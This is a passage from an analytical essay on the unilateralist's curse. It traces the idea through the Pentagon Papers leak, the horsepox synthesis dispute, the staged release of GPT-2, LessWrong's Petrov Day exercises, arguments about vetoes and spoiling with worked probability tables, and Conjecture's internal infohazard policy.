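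Their second reply is that a wider electorate might have approved of Ellsberg's leak. Gallup (2021) reports a poll from late June 1971, two weeks after The New York Times began publishing the papers. Of the 57% of American adults who had heard about the articles, 58% thought the newspapers had done the right thing and about 30% thought they had done the wrong thing. This supports the reply, but the respondents were judging a publication that had already happened without visible disaster, while Ellsberg would have had to predict their opinion beforehand.

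When a Harris survey asked a different question that same summer, 70% agreed that such documents should stay unpublished if there was any doubt about national security, according to the summary in *The Polls* (1971). Yet 58% also agreed that a democracy must tell people the truth about how it got into the war. Someone trying to imagine the public's vote before the leak could have defended either answer. A determined leaker or censor who can choose both the electorate and the question can usually find a majority on his side.

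How Ellsberg's colleagues would have voted is also uncertain. Bostrom and colleagues say only that most of them "presumably" didn't think a leak would do good. When Kingsbury (2023), in *The Man Who Leaked the Pentagon Papers Is Scared*, asked Ellsberg why so few people do what he did, he answered that many of his government colleagues also opposed the war, but that people in their position keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs, careers and security clearances. Ellsberg is not a neutral witness, and a colleague could oppose the war without wanting anyone to leak secrets about it. But if he is even partly right, his colleagues' silence was only weak evidence that they thought disclosure harmful, and much of the statistical case for heeding silence disappears.

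Ellsberg did not act on impulse either. The Nation's *Daniel Ellsberg Isn't Stopping Now* recounts that he first told senior figures, including the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that the war was unwinnable. He had therefore tried something like the first route, at least on the question of the war itself. The papers appeared nearly two years after he began copying them. In an interview republished by Portside, he said his one regret was not releasing the documents much earlier, when he thought they would have been more effective.

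In their third reply, which concedes the most, Bostrom and colleagues argue that the curse may be real even if lone dissenters have done more good than harm, because it may have offset some other pressure against acting alone. Scholars in past centuries may have been far too deferential to authority, so that a tendency to act too readily brought them closer to the right amount of independent action.

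The model shows that following the principle can make a group worse off if its members are already pessimistic. Suppose four scientists all underestimate the value of publishing by one unit. This has the same effect as applying a threshold of 1, which is best for a group of four. They publish a harmful discovery (V* = −1) about 9% of the time and suppress a good one (V* = +1) about 6% of the time. If they then learn about the curse and each apply the threshold as well, as the principle tells them to, they will almost never publish the harmful discovery but will suppress the good one half the time.

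The curse may have been offsetting excessive deference. If that deference persists, removing the curse alone could do harm, which Bostrom and colleagues compared in 2013 to putting a new boot on one foot while keeping an old moccasin on the other. They also offered luck as an alternative explanation of the historical record. Humanity may in effect have made one large, rash bet on science that happened to pay off, in which case people should adopt the principle now. The 2016 version omits luck and the comparison, but Bostrom and colleagues still conclude only that there is a prima facie case for the principle, which is decisive where the curse is stronger than any opposing bias.

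Whether a group should follow the principle of conformity depends on how its members already behave. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that scientists today have little or no bias against acting alone, since they win prizes for originality and for being first. They offer no measurements, and such prizes don't show that a junior researcher will defy her employer over a dangerous result. The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests instead that people may already conform, without thinking about it, about as much as the curse requires. If so, a conscious policy of conformity would make less sense.

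### Armstrong's limits

Armstrong trusts institutions to contain most of the damage, and thinks a single city would be very unlikely to start cooling the planet over the world's objections, even if it could afford to. Countries settle such matters through long negotiations, which also force them to share information and compare estimates. This is close to the norm of deferring to existing institutions. As Armstrong describes the process, it doesn't require consensus either, because the talks end when the powerful have at least grudgingly agreed and the weaker objectors are few enough to overrule.

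Some institutions depend on people acting against the general view. Most new businesses fail, so the curse may be a fair warning to an individual entrepreneur, but Armstrong thinks society gains from having many people try. Courts, politics and universities similarly make use of their members' biases instead of relying on everyone to reason well.

Armstrong therefore limits the warning to extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. His example of poor regulation is leaded petrol. Governments in the 1920s were badly equipped to detect or control pollution, so its designer should have been much more careful, because nobody else would catch a mistake. Companies today have the same duty wherever regulators are corrupt or influenced by industry. Armstrong expects a large technology company to take more care with new technologies than a small one, because it can release a product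 to huge numbers of people at once, and a popular product is hard to ban later even if it harms many of them. He adds that such a company may still go ahead, as long as it doesn't rely on its own first judgement.

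## How the argument became practical advice, 2017 to 2019

Virus synthesis is a new, weakly regulated technology with a small risk of extreme harm, and those are the three conditions that worried Armstrong. On 19 January 2018, the journal PLOS ONE published a paper by University of Alberta virologist David Evans and his colleagues, who had recreated the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but it is a close relative of smallpox, and nobody had published a synthesis of any virus in that group before. A month later, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse.

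### The horsepox dispute

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. Vaccination had eradicated it by 1980, hardly anyone is immune today, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially hold the virus. In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, Inglesby (2018) argued that the horsepox paper would help someone make the smallpox virus instead of stealing it. He thought the main danger lay in the published information, and that a university's biosafety officers were not well placed to judge that information because their job is to prevent accidents. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018), which appeared the day after the paper, accused the team of crossing a "red line".

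The researchers had two reasons for the work. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, which funded it, hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Its chief advocate, Seth Lederman, pointed to historical writings about the first vaccine (KPBS, 2018). The team also wanted to show that the synthesis was possible. Inglesby rejected the second reason because it would justify creating almost any new danger to prove that the danger exists. Koblentz, in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found that the scientific case for the vaccine was weak and the business case was even weaker. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later said it would have shared its own strain of horsepox.

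Other experts thought the danger was more limited. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that even after publication, such work would remain too technically difficult for some of the people who might misuse it. Some virologists saw no major technical advance in the horsepox synthesis paper. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advised the World Health Organization (WHO) on smallpox research, disagreed, and said it contained things "I wouldn't know how to do". The model predicts more mistaken releases when qualified people's estimates of a danger vary this widely.

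The biosafety officers at Evans's university approved the work, although he thought the authorities might not have fully appreciated its significance. He and Endy both sat on a WHO committee of experts on this question, but Evans didn't seek its approval, and the committee learned of the work only after he had finished. Before publication, several scientists and public health experts wrote to the publisher to argue against publishing the paper. The publisher replied that its internal committee had reviewed the paper and that publication would go ahead.

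Lewis imagined one scientist in a hundred pursuing research that ought to be left alone. If each of a hundred scientists has an independent 1% chance of making that mistake, there is a 63% chance that at least one will make it. But horsepox fits this picture only if other laboratories could have done the work and held back because they thought it unwise, and there is little evidence that they did. Some may have lacked the skill, the money or any interest in an extinct horse disease. If a laboratory never considered the project, its inaction is not evidence that the project was a bad idea. The funder also had a commercial interest, whereas in the model everyone wants only what is best for the world.

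The model fits the journals better. Inglesby pointed out that even if several journals turned down a dangerous paper, one willing journal could still publish it. Their editors would all be judging the same manuscript, so their errors might not be independent, but a determined author could keep submitting until he found the most favourable editor. Inglesby therefore wanted impartial people from several disciplines to review experiments before they began or received funding, and to be much more open about their reasoning. NTI's *Horsepox Research Accentuates Urgency for Global Action to Reduce Biological Risks* similarly called for clear norms, and for those who fund, conduct and publish research to take responsibility. Inglesby wanted outsiders to take part in the decision, but he did not ask for every scientist in the field to have a veto.

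Two years later Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, observed that hardly anyone seemed to notice. One of the critics' main fears was that such syntheses would become routine and many more laboratories would learn to do them. If so, each repetition adds to the danger, and restraint still has value after the first person has acted. The simple model leaves this out. In that model only the first release matters, so indifference to the second synthesis would be reasonable.

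### Advice to effective altruists

By then, effective altruists were giving one another practical advice. In *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), Stefan Schubert and Ben Garfinkel argued that a movement facing great uncertainty often has reason to avoid or postpone choices it can't easily undo, such as growing large or adopting a political brand. Waiting is less demanding than following a consensus rule, because one person can do it without asking anybody.

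In 2018, 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to effective altruists, published a guide by Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel to the ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse. They included the unilateralist's curse and advised readers to consult people with experience in a field before acting in it, but this left the decision to the reader. The EA Wiki's entry on the curse goes further and lists deference to the group as one of the remedies.

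Such advice is easier to follow when the plan is a new charity or a press campaign than when it involves a secret. Its usefulness also depends on whom a newcomer asks, since the experienced people in a small field may all have learned from one another.

### A student's copy of GPT-2

The argument was put to a practical test in AI research in 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a program that was trained to predict the next word in a text and could write coherent paragraphs. The company released a small version in February but withheld larger ones, which had up to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It feared that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers thought withholding the models was a smart precaution, while others thought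 it was a publicity stunt.

OpenAI could keep its own copy of GPT-2 secret but couldn't stop others from building a similar model. The training text came from the public web, the company had described its methods, and the main obstacle was the cost of computing. The groups able to build such a model were in a unilateralist situation, but they did not know one another.

One of them was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, who had spent about 200 hours building his own version on computers that Google lent him. On 6 June 2019 he announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release his version on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". In a longer essay the same day, he explained his reasons and asked for counterarguments. This was the weakest form of consultation, since he would decide what was convincing.

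According to Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on interviews with AI researchers, Leahy had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and its secrecy had made copying the model more attractive to him. He emailed the company and was soon on a call with Jack Clark, its head of policy, and some of GPT-2's developers. Clark told him more about possible misuse, including Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. This made Leahy more worried about releasing the model, but he was still inclined to do it.

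Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, who thought that releasing this model would do little direct harm but was concerned about much more powerful systems that might come later. He argued that by then researchers should be used to taking their time over a release, and that OpenAI's caution was a step towards that norm. Leahy changed his mind at once. He did not want to become the "famous case" of the first person to break the norm, and on 13 June he announced that he would not release the model.

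Leahy reversed his decision because he accepted a new argument about precedent, which changed what he thought the decision was about. His reversal doesn't match any of the decision rules very well. He thought that most of the people who responded to his essay favoured release, so a majority vote among them would have supported it. A consensus rule would have stopped him, but he was not following one, since OpenAI's objections alone had not changed his mind. He also did not infer from other people's silence that his estimate was too high.

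Readers on LessWrong, a web forum used by many AI safety researchers, disagreed about why the argument persuaded Leahy. One suspected that he took it seriously because respected people had treated him kindly. Another replied that an hour with friendly people at OpenAI hadn't changed his decision, and that his stated reasons were good. They also disagreed about his method. One reader thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately before issuing a public ultimatum, but Shlegeris said he would not have called if the plan had been private.

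Less was at stake than Leahy had believed. His *Addendum* explains that OpenAI helped him find out that his model was much worse than the original. On one standard test of predicting text, where a lower score is better, OpenAI's model scored 8.63 and his scored 109.47. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He still withheld it, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and partly because releasing it would undermine his message. Consulting OpenAI had corrected a plain factual mistake, but his restraint probably prevented little or no harm.

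Several companies also held back. AI21, an Israeli firm, thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news but followed OpenAI's schedule out of "respect for our colleagues". This comes close to Bostrom and colleagues' advice to comply in action and defy in thought. Hugging Face, a company committed to open software, also waited. One of its staff told Shevlane that going first would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work it had borrowed. In August OpenAI reported that it had talked to more than five groups with copies of GPT-2 and that nobody had yet released a full-sized one. It concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible".

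In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put their own full-sized copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 online. With several groups able to make a copy, one was likely to be released even if each group would probably wait. If eight groups decide independently and each has a 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all eight wait is only 43%.

The students had thought about the risks, and *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, gave two reasons for release. The first was that two students with no experience of language modelling had copied GPT-2 for about $50,000 in computing, so many others could too. The second was that such models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. The first reason is weak under the reasoning that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, because it doesn't apply in the decisive case, in which nobody else acts.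 The second reason does apply in that case, and others shared it. Rowan Zellers, who led a team that built a similar model called Grover, told Shevlane that the greatest danger lay in not letting researchers study these systems. His team still kept its largest model off the open web at first, but gave it to researchers who asked.

In September the software company Salesforce released a model slightly larger than GPT-2. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, and a staff member admitted to Shevlane that it did so partly because so many similar models existed. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the episode, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could reproduce the results. Leahy, who still had not found out what was wrong with his copy, then released it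 as well, calling it "inferior" in the project notes preserved by Ecosyste.ms.

Shevlane estimates that the effort delayed public access to a model of this quality by four to seven months. OpenAI used the time to study detection and misuse with outside partners. When it released the full model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. As the curse predicts, the group least worried about release decided the matter for everyone, but there is no good evidence that this was a mistake.

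Looking back on the original decision, Clark compared AI risks to financial markets, where an investor may be right about what will happen and still be badly wrong about when (quoted in Willison 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). According to Willison, by 2024 anyone could train the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20.

### The button on LessWrong

LessWrong's organisers tried to make restraint a habit. Each 26 September some of the site's users celebrate Petrov Day, named after Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who helped prevent a nuclear attack during a false alarm in 1983. In 2019 the organisers sent 125 users a code that any one of them could have used to take down the site's front page for 24 hours. Nobody used it. In *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019*, an organiser hoped that hundreds of users would hold back every year and build "a real tradition of not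 taking unilateralist action".

Some of that restraint was accidental. One user found the code in a spam folder after the deadline and wondered how many others had done the same.

The organisers repeated the exercise in 2020 with 270 users. In the email reproduced in *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020*, they told recipients that each code was personal, "so that it will be clear who nuked the site". This time the front page went down, after a user entered his code. He had received a message, made to look like part of the exercise, claiming that the site would go down unless at least five people entered their codes within half an hour.

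Two results are too few to show that the users of 2020 were less trustworthy. If each person had a 1 in 270 chance of entering the code in both years, a group of 125 would still have had a 63% chance of getting through the day without anyone entering it. The way the site went down is more informative. The user was wrong about what his action would do, as a naive actor might be, but someone had deceived him, and the model doesn't include deception. Telling him to hold back unless others agreed might not have helped, because the message implied that others were about to act. Asking the organisers would have exposed the trick, which is presumably why the message gave him so little time.

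In 2021 LessWrong ran the exercise jointly with the Effective Altruism Forum, letting trusted users of each site take down the other. Some people loved it and others sharply criticised it, and one of the organisers apologised in *Petrov Day Retrospective 2021* to anyone it had upset. A user had earlier objected that the site's administrators shouldn't decide unilaterally that other people were now playing a game with their reputations. Another worry was that the exercise would create a false sense of security if people assumed that restraint with one kind of button would carry over to others.

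A commenter on *Petrov Day Retrospective 2021* thought the ritual contradicted Petrov's example. Petrov is famous for refusing to do what was expected of him, and he suffered professionally for it, yet LessWrong publicly named and shamed the person who did the same. The organisers had also told everyone in advance that the right choice was to do nothing, whereas Petrov had to work that out for himself while his warning system indicated the opposite.

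## The objection of 2020 that a veto is also a unilateral act

In March 2020, less than six months after the first Petrov Day exercise, LessWrong's users had a real dispute about whether a post should have been published. Two users had argued in it that people could not rely on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for advice about the new coronavirus. One reader thought that attacking the agency at the start of an epidemic was an information hazard. He cited the unilateralist's curse and complained that the two had posted without consulting anyone, despite noticing the possible harm.

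Zack Davis, another user, went back to the 2016 paper. He had seen people use the curse to justify censorship before, and suspected that some of them were protecting an interest group. He argued that the remedy can also be unilateral. An author who publishes a post that the rest of the forum thinks harmful is acting unilaterally. But if the forum appoints a board of pre-readers, any of whom can block a draft, then a pre-reader who blocks one that all the others would pass is acting unilaterally too. The board would move the decision about what appears from the most optimistic person to the most pessimistic one.

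### Spoiling and the Security Council

Davis was developing a point that Bostrom and colleagues had already made about spoiling. Their everyday examples are a rehearsal that needs every actor, a committee that needs every member for a quorum, and a treaty that takes effect only if all its signatories ratify it. They call such cases "formally equivalent" to the original curse, with "merely the sign reversed", and widen their definition to include them.

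The objection's political example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Early on, the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new members out of the United Nations. More recently, the United States has blocked resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on Syria. In 2011 the United States defended its veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements by saying the resolution would get in the way of peace talks.

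Governments also talk this way when they are pursuing their own interests, so the Council is weak evidence that vetoes result from honest misjudgement. One of Davis's readers pointed out that a veto there may also block less than it seems to, because a group of countries can often go ahead without the Council's approval. Similarly, an author whose draft is rejected on one forum can post it on another.

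A person who holds a veto can correct for spoiling on her own, just as someone considering publication can correct for the curse. Bostrom and colleagues advise her to ask what the act is probably worth if she is the most pessimistic member and everyone else is in favour. The best thresholds for vetoing are those for publishing with the sign reversed, so each of four veto-holders should object only when her estimate is below −1.

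### The bureaucrat's curse

The philosopher William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, called spoiling the "bureaucrat's curse" in *EA and the current funding situation* (2022), with thanks to Nick Beckstead. He presented it as a separate danger from the unilateralist's curse, although the 2016 definition covers both.

MacAskill was writing about informal vetoes of new projects. Someone asks for comments on a plan, one person objects strongly, and going ahead then feels irresponsible even when it would be right. In the model, someone who treats any single objection as final is less likely to proceed the more people she asks. If the plan is good (V* = +1), at least one of five advisers will object 57.8% of the time, and at least one of twenty 96.8% of the time. Someone who consults widely therefore has to be willing to overrule objections, or she will drop nearly every good plan.

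He thought effective altruists were generally too cautious, and had even seen people use unilateralism to argue against competition, as if every organisation in the movement should be a monopoly. He recommended following the median view. His argument rests on his own impressions, and he was urging the movement to spend more boldly at the time. Much of the money he was counting on came from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November.

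He observed that the harmful projects he had heard about tended to come from people who were grabbing power or didn't care what others thought, while people who worried about acting unilaterally got feedback quickly and changed course. If that is typical, a stricter rule on when to disclose will mostly restrain careful people, because the others will ignore it.

### Five people under five rules

How much a veto costs depends on what the group would use instead. Take five scientists with independent, standard normal errors, each of whom favours release if her own estimate is positive. Each is wrong 15.9% of the time, whether the true value is −1 or +1. The chance of release then depends on how many approvals the group requires:

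| Approvals required | Harmful discovery (V* = −1) released | Good discovery (V* = +1) released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone may act) | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 99.7% |
| 3 (majority rule) | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 0.28% | 81.9% |
| 5 (consensus rule) | 0.01% | 42.2% |

Under a consensus rule, five people suppress the good discovery 57.8% of the time, exactly as often as they release the harmful one when each can act alone. Under a majority rule, they make each mistake 3.1% of the time. Vetoes therefore make sense only if wrongly releasing a discovery is much worse than wrongly withholding one.

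To see how much worse, let a wrongful silence cost 1 and a wrongful release cost C, and suppose that good and harmful discoveries are equally common. The expected losses on one discovery of each kind are:

- Majority rule: 0.0310C + 0.0310
- Consensus rule: 0.0001C + 0.5784

The consensus rule loses less when 0.0309C is greater than 0.5474, so C must be above about 18. Here the values −1 and +1 represent how hard the discovery is to judge, while C represents how much a mistake matters. By symmetry, letting anyone publish beats a majority rule only if a wrongful silence does more than about 18 times as much harm as a wrongful release.

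This gives considerable support to vetoes over catastrophic information, since publishing a workable design for a pandemic virus could easily be more than 18 times as bad as withholding a harmless paper. It gives much less support to a veto over criticism of a public agency. Two participants in the CDC dispute were in effect disagreeing about C. One argued that if people publish more freely, readers will get more good criticisms along with more bad ones, and that this is worthwhile. The reader who had complained replied that the post attacked the credibility of the one institution able to respond to the epidemic.

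People can easily set C too high if they look only at how frightening the information is. The scientists with the airborne HIV have to compare the deaths publication might cause with those silence might cause if the virus appears and nobody has prepared a defence. Both numbers could be in the millions, in which case C would be far below 18.

### Between a majority and unanimity

A group of five can require four approvals, as a two-thirds rule would, instead of three or five. When C is 18, the expected loss per pair of discoveries is about 0.59 under majority rule and 0.58 under consensus, but 0.23 when four approvals are required. Comparing the veto only with majority rule therefore makes it look better than it is.

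The four-vote rule and the consensus rule differ only when four people approve and one objects. Each person is right 84.1% of the time and wrong 15.9%, so each vote shifts the odds by a factor of 5.3. The objection cancels one approval, and the other three leave odds of 5.3 × 5.3 × 5.3, or 149 to 1, that release would do good. Letting the lone objector block release is worthwhile only if a wrongful release is more than 149 times as bad as a wrongful silence, meaning that C exceeds 149. A split of three to two leaves odds of 5.3 to 1, so requiring four approvals is best whenever C is between 5.3 and 149.

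These figures assume that half of all discoveries are harmful. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, after conceding that strict consensus was "the wrong prescription", suggested that the bar for release should rise with the chance of harm. The calculation supports this. To justify requiring unanimity rather than four votes, C has to exceed only about 17 if nine in ten of the discoveries under review are harmful, but about 1,300 if nine in ten are good.

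Shared errors strengthen the case for a veto considerably. If half the variance in each person's error comes from a common source, four approvals are much weaker evidence. A consensus rule then beats a majority rule once C passes about 3.4, and beats a rule requiring four approvals once C passes about 6. But consensus also protects the group less, because all five people now approve the harmful discovery 1.5% of the time instead of 0.01%. A defender of vetoes in a small, close-knit field can fairly use this argument, but it also supports finding reviewers from outside the field.

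Larger panels widen the gap between a two-thirds rule and unanimity. If errors are independent, nine people who require six approvals release the harmful discovery 0.09% of the time and the good one 95.9% of the time. If all nine must agree, they release the good one only 21.1% of the time. As a panel grows, a two-thirds rule tends toward releasing anything with a true value above 0.43, the point at which two thirds of estimates are positive. This margin of safety is fixed, while the margin under a consensus rule grows with every new member.

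Each voter can also guard against harmful releases by applying a stricter standard. If each of the five approves only when her estimate is above 0.5, a simple majority releases the harmful discovery 0.27% of the time and the good one 82.5% of the time. Requiring four approvals from voters with a lower threshold gives almost exactly the same rates. A group that asks its members to raise their standards and also gives each of them a veto is therefore correcting for the same risk twice.

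### Voting after publication

Davis doubted that a forum like LessWrong needed pre-readers to deal with the curse. He suggested that users' votes on posts are a sufficient check if the penalty for an unpopular post is enough to prevent the harm. For example, most users know better than to post someone's home address, and if one user misjudges and posts it, a large majority will vote the post down. A post that most readers approve of might still be dangerous, but that would be the majority's mistake, not a case of the unilateralist's curse.

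The example is a poor one for his case because, as a reader quickly pointed out, nobody can easily take back an address once it is public. Voting happens after the act, so it works only where harm builds up slowly or where low scores lead authors to behave better next time. The same reader thought that most forum activity is like this, small and often repeated. That seems right for ordinary posts, which are far more common on a forum than posts about pathogens.

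Some users proposed showing a risky post only to people who had logged in, so that it could not spread widely. The reader who had complained about the CDC post said this would remove 95% of his concern. He argued that without such a feature, the decision has to come before publication, because once a post has gone viral it is too late to decide that it was a mistake.

A virologist may recognise a dangerous detail that most voters miss. Her vote will count for little unless she explains the danger, and a public explanation looks much like an attempt to veto the post. If the danger is real, readers will also learn from her explanation which part of the post to study.

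The voters may also be different people from those who could have written the post. Suppose five specialists know how to make a virus more contagious, four keep quiet, and the fifth writes it up for a thousand readers who find it fascinating. The post earns a high score, but the most optimistic of the five people able to judge it has still decided for everyone. Davis's suggestion works best when authors and voters are similar people who know the same things.

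LessWrong's administrators did not leave everything to votes. *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies* (Pace, 2020) explains why Pace would not delete the CDC post. He thought it helped readers decide which official advice to trust, and that a crisis was the best time to press for better institutions. He also denied that this was a case where 95% of people think a post is bad and 5% think it is good. But if someone posted a best guess at how to build a pathogen that could kill 1% or more of humanity, he would move the post back to the author's drafts, talk to the author and bring in people who had thought about the subject.

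This gives one administrator a narrow and fairly mild veto. Pace believed that people working on biological catastrophes agreed on suppressing only two kinds of information, pathogen designs and weaknesses that an adversary could exploit now. The author could argue back and still publish elsewhere, though without LessWrong's prominence in search results. Pace first wrote that he could also imagine taking down advice on escaping quarantine, but then added that such advice often comes from people protesting against a government they distrust, and that he no longer had a rule he was confident in.

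### Letting pre-readers vote

Davis's objection applies to the veto, but a forum can have pre-readers without giving them a veto. A commenter immediately made this point and suggested that the pre-readers and the authors vote. If five pre-readers decide by majority, they pass 3.1% of harmful drafts and 96.9% of good ones (again with values of −1 and +1).

Counting the author's vote weakens the check, because anyone who submits a draft has already decided in its favour. When the author votes with four pre-readers, a majority passes 12.1% of harmful drafts. Letting the author choose the pre-readers may weaken the check further. One Effective Altruism Forum user recalled that his friends had judged a text of his safe, while people who didn't know him thought it unsafe.

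A rejected author could also appeal. Suppose a draft can go to up to three separate panels of five, each of which must be unanimous to approve it. If all fifteen readers' errors are independent, at least one panel will pass a good draft 80.6% of the time and a harmful one only 0.03% of the time. But few fields have three panels that independent, and every panel adds five people who know the secret. With unlimited appeals, an author would eventually find a panel that approved the draft.

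Another design keeps the veto but separates it from an ordinary "no". *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) analyses a rule under which each person can consent, dissent or veto, and a proposal passes if a majority consents and nobody vetoes. It uses the Security Council to illustrate why real organisations have such rules. In its simplest example, three people with the same goal each have a clue that is right two times in three. If every objection is a veto, people with mild doubts are reluctant to object, and about 88% of the time the group makes the decision its combined clues support. If people can also dissent without vetoing, the group can do so every time.

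For pre-readers, this would mean voting "no" on a draft that seems unwise and saving the veto for something like a recognisable recipe for a weapon. According to the analysis by Bouton and colleagues, a veto is appropriate when one person's bad news is strong enough to outweigh good news from everyone else. An expert who spots a working recipe could pass that test, but a pre-reader with a general sense of unease would not. The benefit is smaller if pre-readers can talk frankly before voting, because they can explain how serious their doubts are. A pre-reader who wants the draft suppressed for private reasons will veto it under this rule, as he would under plain unanimity.

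## Secrecy rules and advice against speaking out, 2020 to 2025

In September 2020, six months after the dispute over the CDC post, Vanessa Kosoy asked LessWrong's users to agree on rules for when to keep their own research secret. Kosoy works on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. She pointed out that research meant to make AI safer sometimes also shows how to make it more powerful, which researchers call advancing its "capabilities". She thought it unreasonable to expect every researcher to decide alone what to publish, and wanted a public debate that would end in a consensus or at least a range of reasonable policies.

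### The request for a policy

Kosoy worried that researchers who each behave sensibly might still do badly together, a problem close to the unilateralist's curse, which she did not mention. One reader described the curse without naming it and thought that consulting senior colleagues would reduce it to a smaller problem, in which the organisation with the laxest standards decides for everyone.

In the model, majority votes within organisations greatly reduce the chance that a harmful discovery is published. Suppose 25 scientists, five at each of five organisations, know of such a discovery (V* = −1). If each scientist acts alone, the chance that at least one publishes it is 98.7%. If each organisation holds a majority vote, the chance that at least one organisation publishes it is 14.6%. The reader warned that the remaining risk would make organisations reluctant to share their work with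 one another, including work on safety.

Another reader proposed a test that a researcher could apply without consulting anyone. The reader pictured alignment and capabilities in a race, each with an unknown finishing line. On this view, a result is worth publishing if it adds more alignment per unit of capabilities than future research as a whole will. Kosoy replied that a researcher whose results are usually far better than the world's should hold back a result that only just passes, because her own future work raises the average it has to exceed.

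David Manheim, who did cite the curse, thought it unwise for AI safety researchers to decide among themselves what to withhold from the public, without input from the wider machine learning community, whose work the rules would affect. He added that rules from outside a field make people in it defensive. Kosoy answered that she wanted guidelines for her own research and that of other alignment researchers. She said the wider AI community didn't share her assumptions and was the group she most wanted to keep results from.

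Her answer implies that the curse does not apply to most of the field, because the model assumes a shared goal and Kosoy believed that most of what the wider community did was actively harmful. Keeping secrets from people whose work one thinks is dangerous may be sensible, but for reasons other than the curse. The curse still applies among alignment researchers, but they have accepted similar premises about AI, so a vote among them would do little to correct a mistake in those premises.

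The discussion produced no procedure. Kosoy expected any policy to be voluntary, with one incentive for people who pledged to follow it, which was that they would earn more trust and might gain access to unpublished work. Researchers didn't need anyone's agreement to publish, and they would have made the final decision in any disagreement.

### Conjecture's procedure

As a student, Connor Leahy had withheld his copy of GPT-2. He later helped found EleutherAI, which develops AI models in the open, and then Conjecture, an alignment company in London. He had found secrets hard to manage in an open group, and he wanted Conjecture to have rules ensuring that information spread only deliberately, because its spread can't be reversed.

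The company Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in July 2022. The policy applies only to information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), such as code or techniques that train AI systems faster. Conjecture also included the fact that it was using, or was even interested in, a technique that others had already published, because this could draw attention to the technique. The policy expressly excludes information that would merely harm the company's reputation.

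Conjecture used the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse in its secrecy policy, though it didn't cite the curse. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping the company's secrets, there is only a 21% chance that all 30 will keep them. At 99% each, the figure is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%. The policy is mainly about accidental leaks, whereas the curse concerns deliberate releases. Conjecture's first remedy was to reduce the number of people who know a secret. At 95% each, a group of five has a 77% chance of keeping it.

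Each Conjecture project gets one of three labels. Only people named in an access document may know about a "secret" project. A "private" project may be shared with stated groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or the staff of another alignment organisation, and anyone may know about a "public" one. Leahy, as "infohazard coordinator", has access to every secret and private project, while other employees ideally don't know how many secret projects exist.

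When a project begins, its leader and the coordinator discuss what it covers, what people have already written down about it, who knows and who needs to know, and then choose a label. Any technical or conceptual project that might conceivably advance capabilities should start as a secret. After that, the agreement required depends on the change:

| Change | Who must agree | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
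| Start a project as secret | Anyone may ask, and the coordinator normally accepts | The coordinator must justify a refusal |
| Tell one more person a secret | The project's members and the coordinator | The coordinator decides, and can veto even a unanimous team |
| Secret to private | Every member and the coordinator | It stays secret |
| Private to public | Every member, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders | It stays private |
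| Private or public to secret | The coordinator and usually the project leader | Whoever proposed the change must make the case for it |

Publication thus requires consensus inside the company and roughly a two-thirds majority outside it. Suppose a secret project has a coordinator and five other members, and "a strong majority" means three out of four outsiders. If all ten people judge independently, with the errors assumed in earlier examples, a result worth publishing (V* = +1) goes from secret to public 31% of the time. Discussion should raise this rate, since members can correct one another's mistakes before anyone objects.

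The outside reviewers are the better part of the design, because a single reviewer's objection need not stop publication and they may notice errors that the whole team shares. It is less clear how independent they would have been. Conjecture was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, who were all alignment researchers and had all commented on the policy itself, as had Kosoy.

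Conjecture's employees sign non-disclosure agreements, and anyone who deliberately breaks the policy loses their job. The coordinator judges whether a breach was deliberate. If Leahy is the suspect, his co-founder Gabriel Alfour decides. Conjecture also wanted keeping a secret to require "zero social capital", so that nobody would feel awkward about asking for secrecy. This removes an ordinary pressure towards openness, which the procedure already makes difficult.

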